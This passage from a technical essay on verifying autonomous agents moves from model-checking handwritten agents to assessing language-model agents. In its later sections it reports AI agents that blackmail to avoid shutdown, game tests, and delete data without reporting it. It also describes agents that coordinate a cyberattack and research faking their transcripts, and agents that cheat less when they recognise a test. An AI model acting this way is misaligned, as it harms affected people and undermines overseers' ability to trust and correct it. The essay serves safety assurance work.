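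□((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right))

The agent can satisfy both formulas only if their conditions never hold at the same time. For example, the program could delete the agent's belief that it is changing heading as soon as the agent starts to avoid another aircraft. The formulas do not show whether the people who wrote the rules intended this.

Good pilots also know when not to follow a rule, a kind of judgement they call airmanship. Webster and colleagues point out that "in situation A do B" often means "do B unless it is likely to cause a serious problem". A follow-up study by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, expanded the list to 23 properties. Fifteen of the requirements came from interviews with experts about airmanship. One property was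 false for a version of the agent, so the researchers traced the error, corrected the program and checked it again.

The follow-up also covered a rule about distance, which the first study had avoided. To prove that the aircraft always stays at least 500 feet from an intruder, the researchers had to give the model checker a description of distance, time and separation. This proof is more informative than one about the agent's beliefs, but it depends on the accuracy of that description, which they propose assessing with flight simulations.

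### Satellites that change formation

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* describes an agent that controls a satellite as it moves into position in a formation. If one of the satellite's thrusters develops a leak, the agent can switch to a second fuel line. The developers had written and tested this program before anyone tried to verify it. In simulation, a "gremlin" program had introduced hardware faults, and in the laboratory the testers had pushed satellites off course by hand.

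Model checking still found gaps. For example, the agent had no suitable plan if it learned of a newly broken thruster after it had aborted the manoeuvre, or if a thruster it had repaired broke again. The developers added plans for these cases. In another fault that Fisher describes, the satellite received a message to move elsewhere while it was dealing with a broken fuel line, and then tried to reach two places at once.

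Nobody can prove that a satellite will always stay on its path, because a leaking fuel line may knock it off. The researchers instead verified its response:

□(B¬on_path ⇒ ◇I on_path)

Whenever the satellite believes that it has left the path, it eventually intends to return. Proving that it will succeed requires further assumptions about the thrusters and the navigation software. The researchers state these assumptions in the formula, where a reader can see them, instead of building them into a model. Their results show how quickly the work grows:

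| Property proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If planning and movement succeed and no thruster breaks, the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| The same, if one thruster can break but repairs always succeed | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| If planning succeeds and any of three thrusters can break, the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
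| If all satellites respond, the lead agent can change the formation from a square to a line | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

The researchers called their technology very slow. On their laptop, AJPF examined about one to seven states per second, while checkers for simple models of fixed code can examine many thousands. The time also depends on how much reasoning the agent does to reach each new state, which is why the lead agent's 3,333 states took nearly as long as the 16,609 above.

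### Sixteen combinations in a cruise control

The cruise-control study in the same paper combines a proof about the agent with a proof about the cars' motion. Loos and colleagues had already used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and motion, to prove that cars don't collide if each accelerates only when it is a safe distance from the car in front.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second. The rear car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for half a second before it reacts to a problem, then brakes at 6. The car in front can brake at 8. The rear car covers 15.25 metres before it reacts, by which time it is doing 31 metres per second, and then needs

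31² / (2 × 6) ≈ 80.1 metres

to stop. The front car needs 30² / (2 × 8) ≈ 56.3 metres. The gap must therefore be more than 15.25 + 80.1 − 56.3, or about 39 metres.

The agent does none of this arithmetic. It has the goal of driving at the speed limit, and it receives four yes-or-no perceptions: the distance is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. AJPF proved that

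□(A accelerate ⇒ B safe)

so the agent accelerates only when it believes that the distance is safe. If the belief is always correct, and the car moves as Loos and colleagues assume, their proof then rules out a collision.

Four perceptions give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. An engineer might reasonably assume that nobody brakes and accelerates at the same time. That assumption removes the four combinations in which both pedals are pressed, so the check has only 12 to cover and runs faster.

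The assumption that the driver never presses both pedals at once can hide a fault. In the published program, the plan that responds to the accelerator pedal applies only if the agent believes that the distance is safe and does not believe that the driver is braking. If the programmer forgot the condition about braking, the omission would make no difference in the 12 remaining combinations, so a check that the car never accelerates while the driver brakes would still succeed. On the road, however, a driver might brake hard for a child whom the car's sensors have missed, while a faulty sensor reports that the accelerator is also pressed. If the agent believed that the distance to the car in front was safe, it would accelerate towards the child.

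The researchers kept all 16 combinations because their method leaves out the physical side of the system and so tries every input the agent could receive, including physically implausible ones. They add that the case with both pedals may not be so implausible, since a malfunctioning sensor could report it. An engineer who excludes the four cases should record the assumption so that a runtime monitor can detect when it fails.

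### False beliefs

The most obvious weakness of these proofs is that beliefs can be false, especially when they come from a neural network. Suppose an engineer has proved that the inspection robot's agent orders a stop whenever it believes that a person is in its path. The person detector misses 1 person in 1,000, and the brakes fail to respond to 1 order in 10,000. The robot then fails to stop for at most

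0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011

or 11 people in 10,000. The proof guarantees that the agent's own choice adds nothing to this figure, but nearly all the remaining risk comes from the detector, and only testing can show how large that risk is.

False beliefs can also come from sources other than learned perception. The rubble-clearing robot records that it has arrived as soon as it issues the command to move, without checking its position. If its wheels slip, it will lift rubble in the wrong place, even though every proof about its choices is still correct.

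*Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) argues that checks of autonomous decisions must include this uncertainty. It models an unmanned aircraft's decisions in the probabilistic model checker PRISM and takes the figures for each action from small simulations. The satellite researchers also wanted to prove statements with probabilities. In their example, sensor data are correct 98 percent of the time, actions succeed 98 percent of the time, and the agent avoids believing it has reached a bad state 97 percent of the time. Such figures would need a stated mission length because, if errors are independent, ten sensor readings are all correct only 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, of the time. Probabilistic checks also bring back the problem Fisher wanted to avoid, because somebody has to supply realistic probabilities.

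### Missing plans

An agent can reason correctly from true beliefs and still have no plan for its situation. For example, while the rubble-clearing robot is on its way to the site, another rescuer might clear the rubble. The robot would then believe that the rubble is clear, but not that it has arrived or is holding the survivor. None of its four plans applies to that combination of beliefs, so it would have no way to pursue its goal.

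A model checker can find such a gap only if the substitute environment produces the perceptions that expose it at the right moment. For the satellites, the researchers let perceptions change only when the agent acted, which reduced the number of states. With the same simplification, the check would miss the gap in a rubble-clearing robot that starts without believing that the rubble is clear, because the robot's first action takes it to the survivor and it records its arrival before it chooses another plan. To find the gap, the engineer would have to let perceptions change at other times too, which would slow the check.

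Model checking is still better than ordinary testing at finding missing plans, as the satellite study shows, because it tries combinations of perceptions that no tester thought of. But it can only combine perceptions that exist in the program. If the inspection robot has no perception for smoke, AJPF will never check what the robot does in a fire.

### Rules that say the wrong thing

Fisher started with only a few Rules of the Air. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) notes that some passages of the rules allow several interpretations, and that formalising all 15,000 or so words would be impractical. Webster and colleagues add that some rules depend on ideas such as likelihood or another pilot's intentions. An agent that satisfies three formulas, or 23, may therefore still break a rule that nobody has formalised.

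Ethical rules are harder still, because there is often no agreed text to start from. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, verified an agent that drives a taxi on a simple grid. If obstacles block every direction and a collision is unavoidable, the agent chooses an obstacle that would cause low damage, or moderate damage if there is no low-damage option. Using AJPF, they confirmed that the agent always follows this rule.

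"Damage" here means damage to the vehicle. On a real street, hitting a person usually damages a car less than hitting a wall, so a taxi that followed the rule would hit the person rather than the wall. Fernandes and colleagues considered only static obstacles and wanted to show that such plans can be verified, not to produce a rule for real traffic. Their example still shows that a proof can guarantee that a machine will do something terrible.

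A ranking of rules avoids that mistake but can cause others. Suppose the inspection robot's programmer ranks harm to people above damage to the plant, and damage above delay. The requirement is that the agent never selects a plan when it believes another available plan has a less serious worst consequence. The robot finds a leak in a corridor. If it stays to mark the spot, somebody might trip over it, but if it leaves, the leak will ruin a pump. The robot leaves because any possible harm to a person outranks any damage, however unlikely the accident and however important the pump.

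AJPF could prove that the agent always follows this ranking, but the proof wouldn't help anyone decide whether to adopt the ranking. Because the ranking is written down, the people who work on the site can read it, object to it and have it changed. Verification can also reveal conflicts between rules, as with the aircraft that was required to turn both left and right.

### Whether handwritten agents can scale

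The number of perceptions seriously limits what can be verified. The satellite agent could perceive eight possible positions and eight planned destinations, and any of its three thrusters could break. If each of these 19 perceptions can be present or absent, there are 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, combinations after each action, even without the fuel lines. The researchers therefore allowed only one position in each check of a single satellite. They could verify successful repairs for one thruster, but the formula for all three produced a structure too large to build in a reasonable time.

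An agent rarely needs exact sensor values, because other software can signal when a value crosses a threshold. In a group of robots, engineers can check each agent separately and combine the results by deduction. For the searching robot and the rubble-clearing robot, this deduction needs only one extra assumption, that messages from one reach the other. AJPF can also export a model of the program to faster model checkers, although the engineer then has to trust the export.

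Keeping the agent small is probably the most effective answer. Benjumea and colleagues wrote the stop function of their nuclear-inspection robot as an agent with a single safety task. This works for a few critical decisions, but it doesn't equip a robot to handle situations that its programmers never considered. The obvious candidate for handling those today is a language model.

### Adding a language model

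A large language model can choose among an agent's plans without weakening the safety proof. Suppose the inspection robot's agent finds every plan whose guard is true and sends the list to a language model, which picks one. The agent ignores any answer that is not on the list. AJPF can treat the pick as one more random choice and explore every option. If the plan to inspect another pipe has the guard "the battery has enough charge", then

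□(A inspect ⇒ B enough_charge)

holds whatever the language model picks.

Requirements that something eventually happens are harder to satisfy. If waiting is always on the list of options, the language model might choose it every time, and the robot would never finish its mission. The programmer can prevent this by removing waiting from the list after, say, three waits in a row. An engineer must then verify the program with this limit.

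Verification is harder when a language model writes new plans during a mission, because each new plan changes the program that the engineer verified. The satellite researchers suggested in 2013 that the agent might check for itself whether a new plan violates its safety constraints. At the speeds they reported, some checks would take more than an hour, which is too long for a robot standing beside a leak. The requirements may also fail to cover what the new plan does. For example, a formula about inspecting pipes doesn't forbid the robot from pushing a barrel aside to reach one. It is safer to let the language model combine only actions that already have requirements, and to keep the old plans until the new one passes the check.

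Developers can also have a language model write the plans and formulas before release, when there is time to verify them. This could greatly reduce the labour of writing agents by hand. The main danger is that a formula doesn't express what the operator meant, a common fault in the model-written specifications that Ma and colleagues tested. An instruction to "clear the corridor" could become a plan to remove boxes or to send people away. AJPF would check either plan, but it wouldn't show which one the operator meant. However, a plan with a trigger, a guard and a few steps is short enough for the operator to read before the robot uses it.

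## Assessing language-model agents whose goals come from training

Suppose the site's operators replace the inspection robot's handwritten agent with a language-model agent, a large language model that uses tools to work on tasks over many steps. The new agent reads the day's instructions, writes its own plan, calls the tools that move the robot and take photographs, and files a report. Nobody wrote its plans and guards beforehand, so an engineer has no plan library to give a model checker.

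### Four origins in one decision

A test that Anthropic published in 2025 shows that many influences can shape a single choice by such an agent. In one version, the model handles emails in a fictional organisation, and its instructions make serving American interests its main goal. The emails reveal that an employee called Kyle is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in such scenarios.

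In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude models did this. They think the model treats the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it much as an AI in science fiction would, a habit it picked up from the text it was trained on. Reinforcement learning should have corrected this, but Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, and its effects did not carry over well to agents. The written instructions gave the model the goal of serving American interests. The goal of preventing the shutdown appeared only during the task, when the model reasoned that a decommissioned model could no longer serve those interests.

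The agent therefore has features of all four classes. It is a trained system because it learned from text, and an adaptive one because it went through reinforcement learning. Its instructions resemble the fixed rules of an automatic system, and forming a goal during the task is typical of a fully autonomous one. As a result, there is no longer a single answer to what someone would have to change to get a different decision. Training on documents about Claude's intended character, with many stories about well-behaved AIs, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less often when the AI was named Claude than when it had a random name.

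A model does not execute its instructions the way a computer executes code. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three versions of the prompt, for a total of 1,518 runs. With no instruction against cheating, the models cheated at a rate of 33.0 percent, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the rate to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more. Some of those increases may be due to chance, because each model had only 23 runs per prompt.

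Developers also write longer documents for use in training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends its models to have, and acknowledges that a model may not always behave as described. An engineer can use such a document as a rough specification, but training a model on it is not evidence that the model meets it.

### What it means to say that an agent has a goal

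An engineer can look up which belief triggered which plan in a handwritten agent, but has to infer why a language-model agent made a particular choice. To do this, the engineer proposes several explanations, finds a situation in which they predict different behaviour, and runs the agent in that situation.

Suppose the robot's new agent skips the last pipe but reports that it inspected all of them. It may have been saving battery, it may have lost track of the list, or its training may have rewarded reports that look complete. The engineer can repeat the mission with a full battery, then with a list of only two pipes. If the agent still skips the last pipe and reports it as inspected, the training explanation becomes more likely, though other explanations nobody has thought of may fit equally well.

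This approach treats a goal as a description of behaviour. For example, an agent has the goal of producing reports that look complete if that description predicts its actions in new situations better than other descriptions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance.

Researchers disagree about whether a language model has goals of its own beyond those of the character it plays. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) argues that a chatbot is best understood as playing characters, whose apparent aims need not belong to the model. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues that training can produce a model with its own internal objective, which may differ from the one its developers rewarded. The effect of the name "Claude" fits the role-play view better. The difference matters for verification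 because a stable internal objective would persist in new situations, while a role might disappear when somebody rewords the prompt. Tests that use only one name and one framing cannot distinguish between the two.

### Scenario tests

In a scenario test, researchers give an agent an ordinary task in a setting where misbehaviour would help it, and count how often it misbehaves. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a scenario test for reward hacking, which means passing the check on a task without properly doing the task. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free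 up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

The tracker and a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), give these rates:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
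| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

An average can hide large differences between scenarios. A rate of 0.8 percent over 25 scenarios could mean that Astra cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, since 20/25 = 0.8. An operator whose work resembles that one scenario should then expect a rate of 20 percent. A high enough average shows that the cheating was spread over many scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25, because cheating in every run of 15 scenarios would give an average of only 60 percent.

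Results also depend on who designs the scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate in Gray Swan's test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent.

Assessors also need a way to detect cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to review each run, and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead builds loopholes into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the loopholes that the designers planted. Asking the agent whether it cheated is unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin,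 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

An agent that rarely cheats when tested alone may cheat when it works in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. The share that cheated was 94 percent when the teammate's cheat had been accepted and 34 percent when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

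A single run in which an agent cheats proves that it can cheat. If it never cheats in n independent test runs, the rule of three again gives an upper bound of about 3/n on its rate of cheating, with 95% confidence, but only for the mixture of scenarios in the test.

### Training that improves the test score

Developers can also make a scenario test less informative by training on it. Kutasov and colleagues studied this using three tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22 percent of runs on average.

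Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the misconduct. The misconduct rate fell only to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much of this material. But training on scenarios so close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The researchers call this kind of training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

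In another set of training material, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave them careful advice. None of the scenarios had an AI facing a dilemma. Training on this material produced the same improvement on the three tests with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which a model revised each answer to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

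An engineer who sees a score of zero on a test needs to know whether the developer trained the model on similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after such training. In very different situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say that even Opus 4.5's score of 0 percent does not guarantee safety in situations outside their tests.

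### Audits of models with planted goals

Nobody knows which hidden goals an ordinary model has, if any, so auditors can't check their findings against a known answer. Researchers can create a test that has one. One team trains a hidden goal into a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

In reinforcement learning, a program called a reward model often scores a language model's answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. One could therefore predict behaviour that nobody had directly rewarded by assuming that the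 model does whatever it has learned that reward models score highly. This is fairly good evidence that this model has an internal objective.

Four teams investigated the model. Three found the planted goal, using conversations with the model, searches of its training data, and analysis of its internal activity. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the goal.

The result gives some idea of how much to trust an audit that finds nothing. Suppose an engineer thinks that there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a harmful hidden goal. If auditors find such goals three times out of four and never raise false alarms, a clean audit reduces the chance to

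(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) ≈ 2.7%

But four teams are a small sample. The true success rate could plausibly be as low as 19 percent, in which case an audit that found nothing would reduce the chance of a hidden goal only to about 8 percent. Planted goals may also be easier to find than goals that arise by accident. The training data here contained documents describing the behaviour, whereas a goal that emerged from reinforcement learning might leave nothing as easy to search for.

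Developers already use this general kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. One of its four supporting claims relies on experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, and the company calls such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" on that evidence alone.

### Reading the stated reasoning

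Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Investigators can save this text along with the agent's actions, search it for passages about the decision in question, and check whether the actions fit the stated reasons.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. The records suggested that they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather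 than to steal the answers.

The agents had also researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they obtained their results. Investigators who rely on transcripts therefore need copies that the agents cannot alter.

Even an accurate transcript may not contain the real explanation. In another test that July, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

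*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This belief was at best part of the explanation for the attacks, because the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

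A model's written reasoning is most useful for monitoring when the model cannot do the task without it and cannot easily control what it reveals. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) examines both conditions at OpenAI. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. The measures of both conditions are imperfect, but they suggest that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

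A search can also find nothing suspicious because it left out the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which models had broken into real systems. The scan missed a fourth case, which was in a set of transcripts it had left out. A later search of about 481 million transcripts, of which a model reviewed 9.2 million in detail, found the same four cases and no others as serious.

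### Examining internal activations

A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers, called activations, that change from layer to layer. Researchers can look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to an idea, such as being tested, even if the model writes nothing about it. In a simplified example, suppose two numbers average (3, 1) on texts about being tested and (1, 1) on texts about ordinary work. The difference is (2, 0), so a high first number suggests that the model is processing the idea of a test. Researchers can subtract this difference from the activations while the model runs and check whether the model acts differently.

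Anthropic examined the internals of its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that it treated audits as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

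The scores do not show how the model would have behaved if it had not been aware of the test. That awareness might have made it more careful in all of those transcripts, or less careful in some. cheema criticises Anthropic for estimating neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A low score also doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the test, because scores from 2 to 5 include cases where it was aware of the test but the awareness had no visible connection to a choice. More generally, if researchers find no pattern for an idea, the model may not represent that idea, or it may represent it in a form that their tools can't detect.

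### When an agent recognises the test

The other methods depend on an agent behaving in use as it does in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a recent model very often considered that it might be in an evaluation, which is a reason to doubt that agents do so. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

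An agent that considers whether it is being tested doesn't distort a test's results if it behaves the same way regardless. To check whether behaviour changes, peralice added one line to the prompt of a scenario in which Fable 5.2 often cheated. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate dropped from 34 to 7 percent. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one scenario, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

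Even so, the numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose an agent cheats in 7 percent of the runs that it recognises as tests and in 34 percent of all others, and it recognises 90 percent of tests without being told. The measured rate is

0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% = 9.7%

The rate is 34 percent in real use, where the agent has no test to recognise. Unlike an ordinary mismatch between tests and use, which may be random, this one arises from the test itself and grows as the agent gets better at recognising tests.

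An agent that believes it is in a simulation may also behave worse than it would if it knew that real people were involved. Mythos 5's written reasoning included the excuse that its attacks were taking place in a simulation. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

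Better test results are also hard to interpret when models can recognise tests. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the AISI scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models noticing the evaluation. The two explanations predict the same test score but very different behaviour in use. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change whether the agent believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. They could do this through the prompt, as peralice did, or through the activations.

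### What can still be proved around the agent

An engineer can prove that an agent's tools meet some requirements without knowing the agent's goals. The proof allows for any sequence of requests from the agent, much as the model of the emergency stop allowed any combination of sensor readings, so the result holds even if the agent behaves badly.

Suppose the robot's agent can read confidential site plans and send messages to outside contractors. Each permission is harmless alone, but together they would let it leak the plans. The engineer adds a variable, *exposed*, which starts as false and becomes true as soon as the agent reads a plan. The message tool works only while *exposed* is false, and nothing resets it. Every message is therefore sent before the agent has read any plan, so no message can contain one. The proof takes a few lines and holds for any language model, provided that the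 agent has no other source for the plans and no other way to send messages. The drawback is that after reading a plan the agent can't message contractors at all, even to say that the inspection is finished.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, describes a more precise system, CaMeL, which protects agents against instructions hidden in emails or web pages (prompt injection). One language model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. Another extracts information from untrusted documents but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the source of each piece of data, and checks a security policy before every tool call. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes, text hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program. It could cause the second model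 to return an attacker's address, but the policy can block the message because the address came from an untrusted document.

On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing such attacks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the protection. The design is poorly suited to tasks where the right steps depend on a document's contents, as when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email. Hidden text can still make the agent give the user a false summary, because that requires no forbidden tool call. People have to write the policies, and if the system asks for approval too often, users may start to approve everything. CaMeL does not examine the planning model's own goals, so if that model adds a step that the user didn't ask for but the policy allows, the interpreter will carry it out.

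Engineers can verify an agent's outputs as well as its tools. A proof checker can accept or reject generated code regardless of why the agent wrote it, but the specification must limit both what the code does and what it returns. A program that sorts photographs by date and secretly copies them to another computer still satisfies a specification that covers only their order.

A plan can be even easier to check than code. Suppose the agent proposes to visit three pipes and return to the charger, and the four stretches use at most 15, 10, 20 and 25 percent of the battery, or 70 percent in total. If the robot has 80 percent left and must keep 15 percent in reserve, a simple program rejects the plan because only 10 percent is certain to remain.

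All these proofs assume that the agent can act only through the channels they cover. This assumption failed in the Hugging Face attack, when agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. In Anthropic's four incidents, even a correct proof about the intended network would not have described the network the models actually used.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. After its own incident, the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its work, including tighter controls on internet access and a review of how it designs tests. These engineering measures are not proofs, although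 some of them allow for proof. For example, an engineer could prove that a given set of network rules blocks every address outside an approved list. Such a list could have kept Mythos 5 away from the software maintainer, but it would not stop an agent from sending a misleading message to an address on the list.

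## Monitoring in operation and combining the evidence

A proof about the inspection robot's brakes no longer applies when the floor gets wet, nor do test results for its crack detector when the site replaces its lamps. Runtime monitors can detect some of these changes while the robot works. Engineers then have to combine the monitoring results with proofs, simulations and tests that each cover only part of the robot.

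### Building a monitor from a formula

Take the requirement that the motor must be off at one of the two cycles after an obstacle signal:

G (obstacle ⇒ (X off ∨ X X off))

A monitor for this formula doesn't have to store the whole run. It only needs to track whether a deadline is pending and how many cycles remain. On every cycle it reads the two signals and looks up its next state:

| Current state | Motor off, no obstacle | Motor off, obstacle | Motor on, no obstacle | Motor on, obstacle |
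|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Idle | Two cycles left | Idle | Two cycles left |
| Two cycles left | Idle | Two cycles left | One cycle left | One cycle left |
| One cycle left | Idle | Two cycles left | Violated | Violated |

Suppose the scanner signals an obstacle at cycle 0 and the motor keeps running. The monitor moves to "Two cycles left" at cycle 0, "One cycle left" at cycle 1 and "Violated" at cycle 2. No monitor could detect the violation earlier, because switching the motor off at cycle 2 would still have satisfied the formula.

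Each cycle takes one lookup, so the total work grows linearly with the length of the run. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) reports the same linear growth in most experiments with a richer notation for monitors. It also repeats a warning that the biggest obstacle to using monitors is specifying what they should check.

Some formulas can never trigger an alarm. For example, no finite run can violate the requirement that the robot eventually returns to its charger, because it may still return later. The monitor for AI agents in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates "violated" from "inconclusive", and advances a watchdog counter while a check stays inconclusive. An engineer can also add a deadline, such as two hours, so that a run can violate the requirement.

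A monitor can check only what the software makes visible. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022) automatically generated monitors for a simulated rover in a nuclear waste store. They first had to make the rover's agent publish some of its beliefs, such as which waypoint it had reached. Over 30 runs, the monitors had a negligible effect on the length of the mission.

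These monitors only detected violations. A monitor can also enforce a requirement by checking each message before letting it through, as Fisher and colleagues describe in their overview of inspection robots, but this adds a delay. Luckcuck and colleagues cite another tool whose enforcement lengthened the average control cycle by 33.5 microseconds. This was an increase of about 957 percent, but it is less than a thousandth of a 50-millisecond cycle.

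### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

The proof that the robot stops within 0.3 metres assumes upper bounds on its speed, its motors' delay and its braking distance (0.2 metres). An engineer can turn each assumption into a formula and generate a monitor from it. If an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies to the robot, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

The monitor has to detect a broken assumption early enough to prevent harm. If the robot first brakes hard on a wet floor when a person is in front of it, a monitor of braking distance detects the slide only as it happens. It is safer to measure braking distance at every routine stop beside a pipe, and to have the robot make a test stop whenever it enters a new area. Other assumptions are easier to monitor. For example, if a proof about a cruise control assumes that the driver never presses both pedals at once, the monitor only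 has to raise an alarm when both pedal signals arrive together.

*Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) combined a model-checked design with a monitor that checked whether the design's assumptions still held. This kept the system safe in more of its environment than the assumptions covered.

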